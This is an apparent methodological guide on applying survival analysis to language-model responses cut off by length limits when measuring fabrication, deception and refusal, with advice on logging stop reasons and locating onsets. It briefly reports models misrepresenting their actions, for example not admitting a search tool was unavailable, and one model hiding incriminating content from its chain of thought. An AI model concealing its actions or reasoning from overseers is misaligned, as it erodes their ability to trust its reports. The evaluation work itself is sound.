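# How to treat truncated model outputs when measuring fabrication, deception and refusal

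## Why a response cut off by a length limit is an incomplete observation

An evaluator measuring how often a language model fabricates, deceives or refuses usually caps the length of each response, and some responses reach the cap before the behaviour has appeared. The same difficulty arises in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long something takes to happen, when observation of a patient, machine or insurance claim stops before the event occurs.

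Suppose an evaluator asks a model three times to write a biography of a little-known scientist. The first response credits the scientist with a nonexistent award, starting at token 640. The second finishes at token 900 and contains nothing invented. The third also contains nothing invented, but a length limit cuts it off mid-sentence at token 1,000.

A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of the advice that models give to patients, uses the common approximation of 0.75 English words per token, so 1,000 tokens are about 750 words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that a model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats the process with the longer text. According to the lecture notes for *COMS 4705*,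 Columbia University's course on natural language processing, the model stops when it produces a special token that marks the end of the text (the end-of-sequence token) or when the text reaches a maximum length (the length limit). A response has reached its natural end if it closes with the end-of-sequence token, and it is cut off if anything else stops it.

Fabrication means presenting invented material as fact, as with the award. Deception means leading the reader towards a false belief when the model has information that contradicts it. Refusal means declining to do some or all of what the user asked. The event is whichever of these an evaluator is measuring, and its onset is the position where it first appears.

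The biography that hit the limit is hard to score. Scoring it as a pass assumes that the unwritten part would have been clean. With a limit of 600 tokens, the biography with the false award would also have looked clean and would have passed on the same grounds. But if we fail the unfinished biography, we count a fabrication that nobody has seen. The choice matters a lot in such a small sample, because the fabrication rate is one in three if the unfinished biography passes and two in three if it fails. Leaving it out gives one in two, which cannot be right for these three responses however the unfinished one would have ended.

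*CARE-Bench*, for example, stopped responses at 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words, and scored each on the level of care it recommended. A response that opens with explanation may be cut off before its recommendation, which can make the score wrong. The benchmark therefore screened for responses that might have scored better with a longer limit, using three criteria: the scored action was wrong, it was less urgent than the reference action, and the text looked incomplete. This screen catches errors in only one direction, because it misses cut-off responses that scored well but would have gone on to say something bad.

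The audit in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) multiplies the share of trials that end at the length cap by the difference in pass rate between those trials and the rest, and treats the product as an upper bound on how far the cap could have shifted the overall pass rate. The product measures how far the cut-off responses, as scored, pull the average, but it does not bound how far the pass rate could have moved had they been completed. If 10 of 100 trials hit the cap and both groups have a 90% pass rate, the difference is zero and so is the product. Yet if all 10 would eventually have failed, the true pass rate is 81%. The paper's defence is that cut-off text often already shows whether the response passes or fails. That is plausible for a refusal, which may be clear from the first line, but much less plausible for a biography that invents an award two-thirds of the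 way through.

### The observed pair, the hazard and the survival function

Survival analysis keeps the cut-off response and records what was observed. The event time *T* is here the token at which fabrication begins, and the censoring time *C* is the token at which observation would stop regardless of what the text contains. For each response, the evaluator sees only the smaller of *T* and *C*, and which came first.

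For the biography with the false award, *T* is 640 and *C* is 1,000, so the pair is 640 and "event". For the cut-off biography, the pair is 1,000 and "censored". We know only that its *T* exceeds 1,000, if the event was coming at all. This is right-censoring, which means knowing only that the event had not happened by the time observation stopped. Bladt and Furrer (2023), in *Expert Kaplan-Meier Estimation*, explain the same pair using disability insurance. A closed claim has a known duration, while an open claim, like the cut-off biography, has lasted a certain time so far and will last longer.

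The biography that finished at token 900 fits neither description. The evaluator saw its ending, and no fabrication can occur after that point. A natural end needs its own code because it is a competing event, an outcome after which the event being measured can no longer occur.

| Biography | Recorded position | What came first | What is known about *T* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains a false award | 640 | Event | *T* = 640 |
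| Finished, nothing invented | 900 | Natural end | The event never happens |
| Cut off, nothing invented so far | 1,000 | Length limit | *T* is above 1,000, or the event never happens |

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) gives a similar example from real data. The model Qwen3-8B was asked to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. One response gave the correct answer in 1,478 tokens. Another rejected 97 because of a long-division error and finished at 3,032 tokens with the answer 353. A third was still testing the prime 43 when it reached the 4,096-token limit. The paper records each response as a length and a code, with 1 for a correct completion, 2 for an incorrect one and 0 for a censored one. Its *T* is the token at which the response finishes, because answers are scored only once the response is complete. An invented award may appear hundreds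 of tokens before the end, so for fabrication *T* is the token at which the fabrication begins, and the response's natural end is a separate event.

Whether a cut-off response counts as censored also depends on which event the study measures. A response might decline the request in its first sentence and then explain itself at such length that it reaches the limit. That observation is complete in a study of refusal, because the refusal came within the first few tokens, but it is censored at 1,000 tokens in a study of fabrication. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) make the same distinction for ovarian cancer patients in *Survival Analysis Part I*. A patient who dies of another cause counts as a death in a study of overall survival and as a censored case in a study of deaths from the cancer.

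Three more quantities describe when the event happens in the text. The risk set at position *t* contains the responses that are still being written at *t* and have not had the event before it. All three biographies are in the risk set at token 640, two remain from token 641 to token 900, and one remains from there to token 1,000, after which the set is empty. The hazard, *h*(*t*), is the chance that the event happens at position *t* among responses in the risk set there. In this sample it is one in three at token 640 and zero at every other position up to the limit. The survival function, *S*(*t*) = Pr(*T* > *t*), is the probability that the event has not happened by position *t*. The biography that finished clean counts as never reaching the event, so *S*(*t*) is 1 through token 639 and two-thirds from token 640 up to the limit. These responses provide no information about later positions.

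The hazard is a local rate and survival is what accumulates from it. If every response carried on indefinitely, survival at position *t* would be the product of the chances of getting past each token:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*)).

If the hazard of fabrication is one in a thousand at every token, the probability of reaching token 1,000 without a fabrication is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so nearly two-thirds of responses would contain one by then. The calculation is more complicated when some responses end naturally before that point, because a response that ends without a fabrication will never contain one.

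Learning from censored responses usually requires assuming independent censoring, which means that responses cut off at a given position would have continued like those still being written there. The responses that continue can then represent the ones that were cut off. In the medical version that Clark and colleagues give, patients lost to follow-up at some point should be as likely to have the event later as patients who stay in the study. The assumption fails in their example of a patient who leaves a trial because the drug is toxic or the illness is getting worse. Such censoring is called informative because it carries information about what would have happened next.

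The assumption matters little for the three biographies. One fixed limit applied to all of them, so every cut-off falls at token 1,000, and the evaluator saw everything up to that point. However, no response continues past the limit, so none can be used to estimate what a truncated one would have contained. The assumption starts to matter when responses stop at different positions, and it can easily fail if the reason for stopping is related to the text. For example, a provider's filter that halts responses when they start to sound dubious would cut off just those in which a fabrication was about to appear.

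### Censoring and statistical truncation

Engineers commonly call a cut-off response "truncated", but statisticians would call it censored, and truncation in the statistical sense needs a different correction. A censored case is in the data, with a record of how long it went without the event. A statistically truncated case never enters the sample, so the analyst may not know how many are missing.

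Shadi, Mirshekali and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life*, give the example of a fleet of power transformers monitored since 1980. A transformer still running today is right-censored. One that went into service in 1950 and failed in 1970 is missing from the data, which makes the fleet look more reliable than it was. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* points out the same gap in patient registries, where people who had the event before follow-up began never appear. An analysis that counts everyone else as at risk from birth includes years in which they could not have died and still been in the data. Similarly, if a provider deleted every response with a fabrication in its first 200 tokens before passing the logs to an evaluator, the remaining logs would show no fabrications in those tokens, and handling the length limit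 correctly would not fix the bias.

An evaluator can also turn censoring into truncation by deleting the cut-off responses. Something close to this happened in *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011), a project on programs that decide whether a logical formula has a solution. The team ran seven of these programs, called SAT solvers, on 4,811 formulas with a cutoff of 1,200 seconds of processor time. They kept only the formulas that at least one solver solved, about 68% of the total. That was reasonable for a project about picking the fastest solver, but the remaining data describe only formulas that some solver could finish within the cutoff.

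The Columbia notes also use "truncation" in another sense. "Truncation sampling" is a family of methods for choosing the next token that rule out the less likely candidates, and it is unrelated to where a response stops.

### Where the idea comes from

The standard reference is Kaplan and Meier's *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (June 1958). Their examples were patients who drop out of contact after an operation and vacuum tubes whose tests end early because someone breaks the tube or needs the test bench for other work. They used "death" for the event being studied, which could be any event that one can sample at random, and "loss" for any earlier end to observation. For each item, they recorded the lifetime or the limit of observation, whichever was smaller, and noted which it was. For most of the paper they assumed that lifetimes and losses are independent, but they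 warned that "in practice this assumption deserves careful scrutiny". They also distinguished censoring from truncation, describing items that come under observation late as "censored on the right but truncated on the left". Böhmer had proposed their estimator in 1912, though by their account later writers lost sight of it, and actuaries had used approximations to it even earlier.

Computer scientists encountered this problem when measuring running times. A SAT solver may finish one formula in milliseconds and need weeks for another of the same size, so researchers stop long runs at a time limit. Xu and colleagues trace the use of stopped runs as lower bounds in SAT research to Gagliolo and Schmidhuber (2006). They took their own method from Schmee and Hahn (1979). It fits a model as though the stopped runs had finished at the limit, uses the model to estimate how long each would have taken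 given that it got that far, refits with those estimates, and repeats until the estimates stabilize. In the team's earlier experiments, dropping the stopped runs and counting them as finished at the limit had both done significantly worse. Even so, *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) reported that most past work on predicting running times did the latter.

In *Too much information*, Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (2022) ran solvers on variants of formulas that had originally taken at most 95 minutes, and some runs went on for more than ten days. They gave each run its own time limit of 5,000 seconds plus a random extra averaging twelve hours. Because the limit was random, it could not depend on how the run was going, so censoring was independent by design.

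Researchers have only recently applied these methods to language models. Nagpal (2025), in *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length under a Context Window*, treated unfinished responses as right-censored to estimate response length, and Jiang and colleagues added correctness the following year. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, count whole responses, whereas the biography example counts tokens. Their *T* is the number of samples needed to get an unsafe response to a prompt, and their *C* is the number of samples the budget allows. If the chance of an unsafe response is one in a million and the budget is ten samples, almost every prompt is censored. They let the budget depend on the prompt but fix it before sampling begins, for much the same reason that Krüger and colleagues drew their limits at random.

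Davidov and colleagues use "unsafe" to mean toxic language, leaks of private information and defamatory deepfakes. Nagpal's event is the end of the response, and Jiang and colleagues' events are right and wrong answers. None of them measures fabrication, deception or refusal, so an evaluator who studies those behaviours is borrowing the method. Its assumption of independent censoring needs the most checking, because an obscure subject might make a biography both longer and less accurate.

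## Choosing what to estimate and how to measure time

Some questions about fabrication do not need the assumption of independent censoring. If a product has the same 1,000-token limit as the three biographies, its users would receive exactly those texts, one in three of which contains an invention. If the product lets the model finish, the share with an invention depends on the missing end of the third biography. *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, a commentary on clinical trials, recommends defining the question explicitly instead of always relying on hazard ratios, because the meaning of a hazard depends on the treatment, the censoring and the other events in the study.

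An evaluator might want to estimate any of five quantities. As before, *T* is the position where the behaviour begins, or infinity if the response ends naturally without it. *L* is the length limit in the product people will use.

| Quantity | Formula | A case where it is the right one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivered rate | Pr(*T* ≤ *L*) | A company wants to know how often its users will receive a fabrication |
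| Cumulative incidence at *t* | Pr(*T* ≤ *t*) | Two laboratories tested with different limits and want to compare results at a position both reached |
| Eventual rate | Pr(*T* < ∞) | A researcher wants to describe what the model does when nothing stops it |
| Hazard at *t* | Pr(*T* = *t*), given that the response is in the risk set at *t* | An engineer is deciding where in a response to check for fabrications |
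| Per-claim rate | False claims ÷ all claims | Readers will take single facts out of long answers |

The delivered rate and the eventual rate are both values of the cumulative incidence, one at the product's limit and the other after every response has ended. The hazard builds that curve. If *G*(*u*) is the probability that a response is in the risk set at position *u*, then

Pr(*T* ≤ *t*) = *G*(1)*h*(1) + *G*(2)*h*(2) + … + *G*(*t*)*h*(*t*).

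A hazard of 1 in 100 at token 2,000 adds only 1 in 2,000 to the cumulative incidence if 1 response in 20 is in the risk set there. Jiang and colleagues found something similar for correct answers to mathematics problems. For all ten model configurations, the hazard of finishing correctly rose early and then declined, but correct answers kept accumulating after the peak, so the peak did not indicate where to stop.

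The fabrication rate among responses that finished is easy to compute but usually wrong. Jiang and colleagues point out that accuracy computed this way describes a population that changes with the token budget, and the same is true of fabrication. Suppose 40 of 100 responses finish within 1,000 tokens and 4 of those contain a fabrication, while 90 finish within 4,000 tokens and 27 of those do. The rate triples from 10% to 30% only because the longer responses are now included.

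The other comes from treating natural ends as censoring, which estimates how many responses would contain a fabrication if none ever ended. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects to the medical version of this quantity because it is often unclear what intervention, if any, would eliminate the competing event. An evaluator can eliminate a language model's natural ends by forbidding the end-of-sequence token, but the model would then write text that no user receives.

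### When the product has the same limit as the test

Estimating the delivered rate doesn't require a censoring model. Suppose a customer-support tool stops every response at 1,000 tokens, and an evaluator runs 1,000 typical prompts with the same limit. Fabrications appear in 80 responses, and another 300 reach the limit without one. The delivered rate is 8%, with an ordinary margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. Those 300 responses count as free of fabrication because users never see what the model would have written next. Dropping them would wrongly raise the estimate to 11.4%.

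A test with a longer limit than the product's also works if the evaluator ignores everything past the product's limit, but a test with a shorter limit does not. The product must also stop responses for the same reasons as the test and have no "continue" button, since pressing it would give users text that the test never produced.

Cutting a response off is also different from asking for a short one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 to 500 words. The 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru includes his appointment as acting chief justice of one court. The 200-word version omits this and gives an incorrect date for his promotion to chief justice of another, so the short biography is not the opening of the long one. If a product tells the model to be brief, the test should too,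 rather than cutting long responses down afterwards.

### Tokens, sentences, claims or turns

So far we have measured position by counting tokens. We could instead count sentences, checkable claims or conversational turns, and this choice can determine which of two models looks more honest.

Suppose a terse model and a wordy model each write biographies with 30 checkable claims. Each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. The terse model uses 10 tokens per claim and puts three claims in each sentence, so each biography takes 300 tokens and 10 sentences. The wordy model uses 30 tokens per claim and puts one claim in each sentence, so each biography takes 900 tokens and 30 sentences.

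| Share of biographies with a false claim | Terse model | Wordy model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By token 300 | 79% | 40% |
| By sentence 10 | 79% | 40% |
| By claim 10 | 40% | 40% |
| By the end of the first turn | 79% | 79% |

The wordy model looks twice as honest at token 300 because it has made only a third as many claims by then. Users of a product that stops at 300 tokens would in fact receive fewer falsehoods from the wordy model, along with much less information. But as a measure of how reliable the two models are, the difference is an artefact of padding, and measuring length in claims instead of tokens removes it.

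A model can also be wordy because it makes more claims. If the wordy model made 60 claims in each biography instead of 30, its per-claim rate would still be 5%, but 95% of its finished biographies would contain at least one false claim.

The ranking of real models can reverse in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports both the percentage of factual claims with an error and the percentage of responses with at least one major error, on prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic. In the underlying chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the reasoning model o3 does slightly better than GPT-4o per claim (12.7% against 12.9%) and slightly worse per response (22.0% against 20.6%). It also makes more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8). Length may not fully explain the reversal, because the claim rate includes minor errors and the response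 rate counts only major ones.

In other tests, length raises a model's score. HealthBench awards points when an answer about health meets listed criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to earn them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.6 Terra leads GPT-6 Astra by 58.7 to 56.9 before the adjustment but trails by 57.0 to 58.3 after it. The penalty is a convention, and a different one could change the order, so evaluators who adjust for length should also publish the unadjusted scores, as OpenAI does.

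Each clock has practical drawbacks. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a comparison between developers should count words or run all the text through one tokenizer. Claims are the natural unit for fabrication, but someone has to extract and check them. Turns suit conversations and agents (models that act over many steps). *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) gave agents up to 20 chances to take a small reward immediately or keep waiting for a larger one, and recorded the step at which each agent first took the small reward. Steps are the obvious clock for that experiment because each contains exactly one decision, but they would be a poor clock for fabrication because one step might contain a single sentence and another several pages.

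Changing the clock from tokens to claims also changes the censoring. A 1,000-token limit cuts off every unfinished response at the same token, which can be a different claim in each. The terse model would reach its hundredth claim by then and the wordy model only its thirty-third. The evaluator therefore has to ask whether responses with few claims per token are more or less accurate than the rest.

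### Whether hidden reasoning counts

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and users may see none of it. Reasoning tokens should count towards the length limit if the provider counts them, because they help determine when the response stops. But the evaluator should measure the position of a fabrication from the start of the answer. If a model invents an award in its reasoning and removes it before answering, it has not presented a fabrication to the user. The evaluator therefore needs two token counts for each response, one that includes the reasoning and one for the answer alone.

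Suppose the limit is 4,000 tokens including reasoning. A model that reasons for 1,000 tokens has 3,000 left for its answer, and one that reasons for 3,900 has only 100. Another response might reach the limit before its answer begins. That response contains no fabrication for the purposes of the delivered rate, but it is useless and belongs in a separate count of failures. For the eventual rate, it is censored at position zero and provides no information about the answer. The longer a model reasons, the fewer answer tokens it can produce before the cut-off, and it may well reason longest on the questions where it is most likely to fabricate.

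### The first error or all of them

Every measure in the table except the per-claim rate stops at the first event. This suits behaviours that are rare, or so serious that one occurrence is decisive, but it works badly for factual errors in long answers.

In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues generated, the text after the first sentence contained about 60 factual claims on average, and roughly 9% of them were unsupported. If errors were independent, more than 99% of responses would contain at least one (1 − 0.91^60). A model with half the error rate would still make an error in 94% of its responses. The position of the first error separates the two models somewhat better, since its median is the eighth claim for the worse model and the sixteenth for the better one. But an analysis of first errors ignores all later claims, which make up most of the text.

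The assumption that errors are independent may not hold. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims and almost none at greater distances. But they measured this within each biography, relative to that biography's average, so it leaves out differences between subjects. Suppose the error rate is 1% for famous people and 17% for obscure ones, in equal numbers. The average error rate is still 9% and the average number of errors per biography is still 5.4, but the share of biographies with at least one error falls from over 99% to 73%.

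That average is the mean cumulative count, the expected number of events per response by position *t*. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* describes it as a classical quantity for events that can happen to the same person repeatedly. Entrop, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Estimation of the Mean Number of Events*, give hospital admissions as an example, with death as the competing event. They write the mean as the integral of *S*(*u*)λ(*u*) from 0 to *t*, following Cook and Lawless. For a response, with positions counted in tokens, this becomes

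*M*(*t*) = *W*(1)*m*(1) + *W*(2)*m*(2) + … + *W*(*t*)*m*(*t*),

where *W*(*u*) is the probability that the response has not reached its natural end before position *u*, and *m*(*u*) is the average number of new fabrications there among responses that are still going. A response that has already contained a fabrication stays in the calculation until it ends or hits the limit, whereas a first-event analysis removes it.

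Suppose the biography with the false award later contains an invented university post at token 700 and an invented marriage at token 820. The cumulative incidence at token 1,000 is still one in three, but the mean cumulative count is three fabrications over three responses, or one per response. If all responses have the same fixed limit, the mean cumulative count up to that limit is a plain average.

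*Cumulative burden of 144 conditions, critical care hospitalisation and premature mortality*, a study of cancer patients, expresses the count per 100 people. On that scale, an error rate of 9% in biographies of 60 claims each would be 540 errors per 100 biographies. The R package *mccount*, available on CRAN, calculates the count. Entrop and colleagues offer another tool, which fits smooth curves. In their simulations, it had little bias when earlier events did not change the rate of later ones. That condition is worth checking for biographies, because an invented employer may lead to an invented job title.

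Counting every fabrication takes more labelling work, because someone must check the whole response instead of stopping at the first fabrication. The total is also the same for one response with three fabrications as for three responses with one each. When a behaviour is common, an evaluator should publish the count next to the share of responses affected.

### Which behaviours have an onset

All of this is easiest for fabrication, because an invented claim has a specific location in the text. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) studies detectors that monitor text as a model produces it. It treats the start of a hallucination as a change-point and measures how many tokens reach the user before the alarm. It also cites evidence that the first token of a hallucinated passage is much easier to detect than the rest. Detection scored about 0.8 for the first token and about 0.5 for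 later ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A refusal also occurs at a particular point in a response, but the model can reverse it. A response may open by declining and then provide most of what the user asked for, or it may answer half the question and decline the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5 card argues that a sharp line between helping and refusing is especially unsuitable for subjects such as biology, where a general answer may be safe and a detailed one dangerous. Suppose 40 of 100 responses open with a refusal, and 10 of those go on to comply between tokens 100 and 300. The cumulative incidence of a first refusal is 40% and cannot fall as the responses continue, but the share that stand as refusals at token 300 is 30%. A test with a 100-token limit would give 40% for both. A study can therefore stop observing a response at an opening refusal only if it is measuring first refusals.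 To measure whether the user eventually gets help, it has to let the response reach its natural end.

Deception by omission has no onset, unlike a false statement that all the tests passed, which appears at a specific point in the output even though the model could still correct it. OpenAI defines deception in the same card as a response shown to the user that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. One evaluation in the GPT-6 Astra card gives the model a task that would normally require search, makes the search tool unavailable, and measures how often the final message fails to acknowledge this. The model could acknowledge it in the last sentence, so there is no earlier token at which the deception has begun.

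For deception by omission, the evaluator can use the coding that Jiang and colleagues use for correct and incorrect answers. *T* is the point where the response ends naturally, the outcome is either deceptive or honest, and the outcome of a cut-off response is unknown. Omissions are also an exception to the rule that a clean cut-off response is clean in a product with the same limit. If the limit removes a closing sentence in which the model would have stated that search was unavailable, the cut-off response misleads the user even though the full response would have been honest. The evaluator should count it as misleading output but not as evidence that the model tends to deceive.

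Comparing an answer with the model's reasoning, or with what the model has shown elsewhere that it knows, also requires a reliable record of both. OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Agreement between an answer and the model's reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of honesty for Astra than for Sol.

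## Recording when the behaviour began and why the text stopped

To estimate a cumulative incidence, the evaluator needs to know how long each response was, why the text stopped and where any fabrication began, in addition to whether the response passed or failed. Most of this is easy to save when the response arrives, but it can be impossible to reconstruct a year later.

| Field | Entry for the cut-off biography | What can go wrong |
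| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Full text, with an ID for the scientist | Repeated samples look like separate subjects |
| Model | Exact version that answered | A fallback model answered instead |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, software version | Someone changed them during the run |
| Length limit | 1,000 tokens | The limit also counts reasoning or input |
| Observed length | 1,000 answer tokens, no reasoning tokens | The two counts get merged |
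| Stop reason | Output limit | The provider's label is ambiguous |
| Event type | None so far | "None so far" becomes "none" |
| Onset | After token 1,000, or never | A block-by-block check gives only an interval |

Each response's record should include the limit it ran under, because the limit may change during a study. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, lets an operator change settings such as the time limit during a run. Its log reference, *inspect_ai.log*, describes a function that combines the launch settings with every later change to give the settings at the end of the run. Those final settings would be wrong for a response that finished before the limit changed.

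Software updates can also change where a run stops. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a 31 October fix that changed what happens when certain agents running in a sandbox reach a limit. The limit now ends only that agent instead of the whole test case. Two runs with identical settings, one before the update and one after, could therefore stop in different places.

### Stop reasons and how they appear in logs

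The table gives the usual log entry for each kind of stop and one way to code it in a study of fabrication. These codes apply when no fabrication appeared before the text stopped.

| What stopped the text | Typical log entry | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural end | `end_turn`, `STOP` or "completed" | Competing event |
| Output limit | `max_tokens` or `max_output_tokens` | Censored |
| Full context window | `model_context_window_exceeded`, or the same entry as the output limit | Censored |
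| Timeout | A time limit in the evaluation framework | Censored |
| Message limit in an agent run | A message limit in the evaluation framework | Censored |
| Safety filter | `refusal`, `content_filter` or `SAFETY` | Censored, with its own label |
| Endless repetition | Usually the output limit | Censored where the loop begins, with its own label |
| Crash | An error in place of a stop reason | Censored if text survives, otherwise missing |

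The separate labels matter because some of these stops may be informative censoring.

Providers divide these categories differently. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* has separate labels for the output limit and for a full context window, which is the most text, prompt included, that a model can handle at once. AWS's *MessageStopEvent*, which covers models on Amazon's Bedrock service, also separates them. OpenAI gives a response that hits either limit the status "incomplete" and the reason `max_output_tokens`. An evaluator can usually tell which limit was hit by comparing the token count with the limit in the request. The difference is worth recording because a full context window stops responses to long prompts sooner, so the censoring position varies with the prompt.

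The ambiguity in Google's `STOP` is more troublesome. According to Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)*, `STOP` covers both a natural stopping point and a stop sequence, a string chosen in advance that halts the text when it appears. If an evaluator had set a blank line as the stop sequence, every biography might end after its first paragraph and look complete. Those responses would be censored, and the simplest precaution is to set no stop sequences.

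Some labels mark a point where the response can continue. Anthropic returns `tool_use` when the model calls a tool that the evaluator's own code must run, and `pause_turn` when a loop of tools on Anthropic's servers reaches its limit, by default ten rounds. The model continues once the code sends back the required content. Anthropic's sample code for handling pauses returns only the final part of the turn, and Anthropic advises in its documentation that developers keep the earlier parts too. Without them, the evaluator would count positions from the wrong starting point and might miss the first fabrication.

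Labels can also be wrong. *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a response that stopped short under a 200-token limit but came back with a status of complete. Cavanaugh (2026), in *Could not finish the message because max_tokens or model output limit*, reports that reaching the limit made the request fail with an HTTP 400 error. These are single reports from users, but the second fault would seriously bias a study whose code discards failed requests and tries again, because the longest responses would never enter the sample (statistical truncation). It is worth flagging every response that comes within a few tokens of its limit, whatever its label, and recording every failed request.

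### Timeouts and limits in agent runs

Timeouts and message limits usually come from the evaluation framework. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes Inspect's limits on clock time, working time, messages, tokens, turns and cost. A test case that reaches a limit stops early, and Inspect still scores it, "albeit nearly always as 'incorrect'". This default makes a model look worse in a test of ability, but it is likely to make the model look better in a test of fabrication, because a scorer looking for false statements will find fewer in an incomplete answer.

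The same limit can stop a response at different points in the text. Clock time includes waiting for a busy server, so a 15-minute limit might stop a response at token 3,000 on one day and at token 5,000 on another. Inspect's working-time limit excludes most of this waiting. Inspect's token limit counts both input and output by default, and an agent typically rereads the conversation at every turn. An agent that writes 500 tokens in each of 20 turns produces 10,000 tokens but also rereads 95,000 tokens of its own earlier text, not counting the prompt or any tool results. Inspect can count output tokens alone, which is better for measuring onset. It also logs the number of turns and the token usage measured against the limit.

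### Safety filters, loops and crashes

Anthropic's `refusal` label comes from separate safety classifiers that detect prohibited content. A model that declines in its own words and then stops should get `end_turn`. Counting only the labels therefore measures the classifiers, while checking only the text may miss what they blocked. Both count as refusals in a study of how often users are turned away, but in a study of how often the model itself declines, a classifier stop is a censored observation, because the model might have gone on to decline.

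Inspect records a refusal as `content_filter`. It also has an option, documented by UK AISI, that passes a request refused by Anthropic's classifiers to other models in turn. The eventual answer then comes from a different model, though it may be a good one.

A filter can also stop a response partway through. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says developers are billed for output tokens up to the refusal. The evaluator should keep the text produced before the refusal, since it may already contain a fabrication. According to Google's documentation, the content is empty if a filter blocks the output during streaming (sending the text piece by piece as the model writes it). If the text was not saved elsewhere, the response gives no information about the hazard at any position.

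Anthropic's and Amazon's lists of stop reasons have no label for endless repetition. A model that falls into a loop typically writes the same lines until it reaches the output limit, so the response looks like an ordinary cut-off one in the log. The evaluator can check for a loop by testing whether the last few hundred tokens repeat an earlier passage. If they do, the evaluator should record where the loop began. Repeated text contains no new claims, so leaving a looping response in the risk set for another 3,000 tokens would make the hazard of fabrication at those positions look lower than it is.

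After a crash, some or none of the text may survive. Inspect can rebuild a log from saved pieces, and by default it marks unfinished test cases as cancelled so that a later retry will run them again. The retry produces a new response, which needs its own record next to the interrupted one. Long responses have more time to crash, so replacing interrupted responses until one finishes would over-represent short ones.

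### Empty answers

A scorer that reads only the text gives every empty answer the same score, even though the causes differ. OpenAI warns that its reasoning models can spend their whole token allowance on hidden reasoning before producing any visible text, and recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting to use them. When this happens, the log contains the status "incomplete", an empty answer and a large count of reasoning tokens, and the response is censored at position zero.

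Anthropic describes empty replies of two or three tokens labelled `end_turn`, which usually occur after a tool has returned a result. The model ended its turn, so this counts as a natural end with nothing invented, although the user got no help. When an empty answer has Google's `SAFETY` label, the filter stopped it. A study that counted all empty replies as "no fabrication" would give a better score to a model that thought for so long that it never answered.

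OpenAI's output token count includes reasoning, visible text and some invisible formatting tokens, so subtracting the reasoning tokens slightly overstates the length of the answer. Tokenizing the visible text gives a more accurate count. Some of OpenAI's models also write visible text before and between stretches of reasoning, and the evaluator has to join those pieces in order before measuring where a behaviour began.

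### Finding the onset

The most direct way to find where fabrication begins is to split the response into separate factual claims, check each against a reliable source, and mark the onset at the first false one. Software that extracts claims often rewrites them as standalone sentences, so it must also save each claim's position in the original text. The evaluator also needs a rule for which token marks the onset. If only the year is wrong in "She received the medal in 1987", the onset could be either the first word or the last, as long as the study applies the same rule throughout.

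If the token limit cuts a response off in the middle of a claim, nobody can check that claim, so the response is censored at the end of its last complete claim. For example, a response that stops at token 1,000 but whose last complete claim ended at token 988 is censored at 988.

Checker errors distort onsets more than averages. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 1% of true claims. In a biography of 60 claims with no fabrications, it will flag at least one claim as false 45% of the time (1 − 0.99^60), and in a biography with a fabrication, it may place the onset too early. Checking every reported first fabrication by hand removes these false alarms and takes much less work than checking every claim, but it does not find fabrications the checker missed.

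Refusal and most forms of deception do not divide neatly into claims, so the evaluator can instead have a judge, usually another language model, assess successively longer prefixes of the response: the first 100 tokens, then the first 200, and so on. The onset lies in the 100-token block where the verdict first changes. For a 1,000-token response, the judge makes ten judgments and reads 5,500 tokens in total. A binary search, which starts in the middle and halves the range each time, needs at most four judgments, but it works only if the verdict changes no more than once. The verdict may well change back. For example, a biography might report that a scientist won a national medal, then say in the next sentence that this is a popular myth. A prefix that ends between the two sentences looks like a fabrication, although the full text does not. Ending prefixes at paragraph breaks reduces this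 problem, and the evaluator can record the remaining cases as a separate event type, "stated, then corrected".

Checking in blocks produces interval-censored data, in which the evaluator knows only that the behaviour began between two positions. If a judge checks the biography with the false award every 200 tokens and first finds the award at token 800, the evaluator should record the onset as "after 600, by 800". Recording 800 would make the fabrication look later than it was, and recording 700 would imply more precision than the check had.

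If every response is checked at the same positions, simple counts are enough at those positions, at least up to the first cut-off. When the positions differ, as they will if each check falls at the end of a paragraph, the standard method is Turnbull's estimator, which Bruce Turnbull published in 1976. It finds the distribution of onsets that makes the recorded intervals most probable. For example, four responses might all contain a fabrication by token 400. In two of them it begins in the first 200 tokens, and in a third it begins in the next 200. The judge checked the fourth only at token 400, so its fabrication could have begun in either half.

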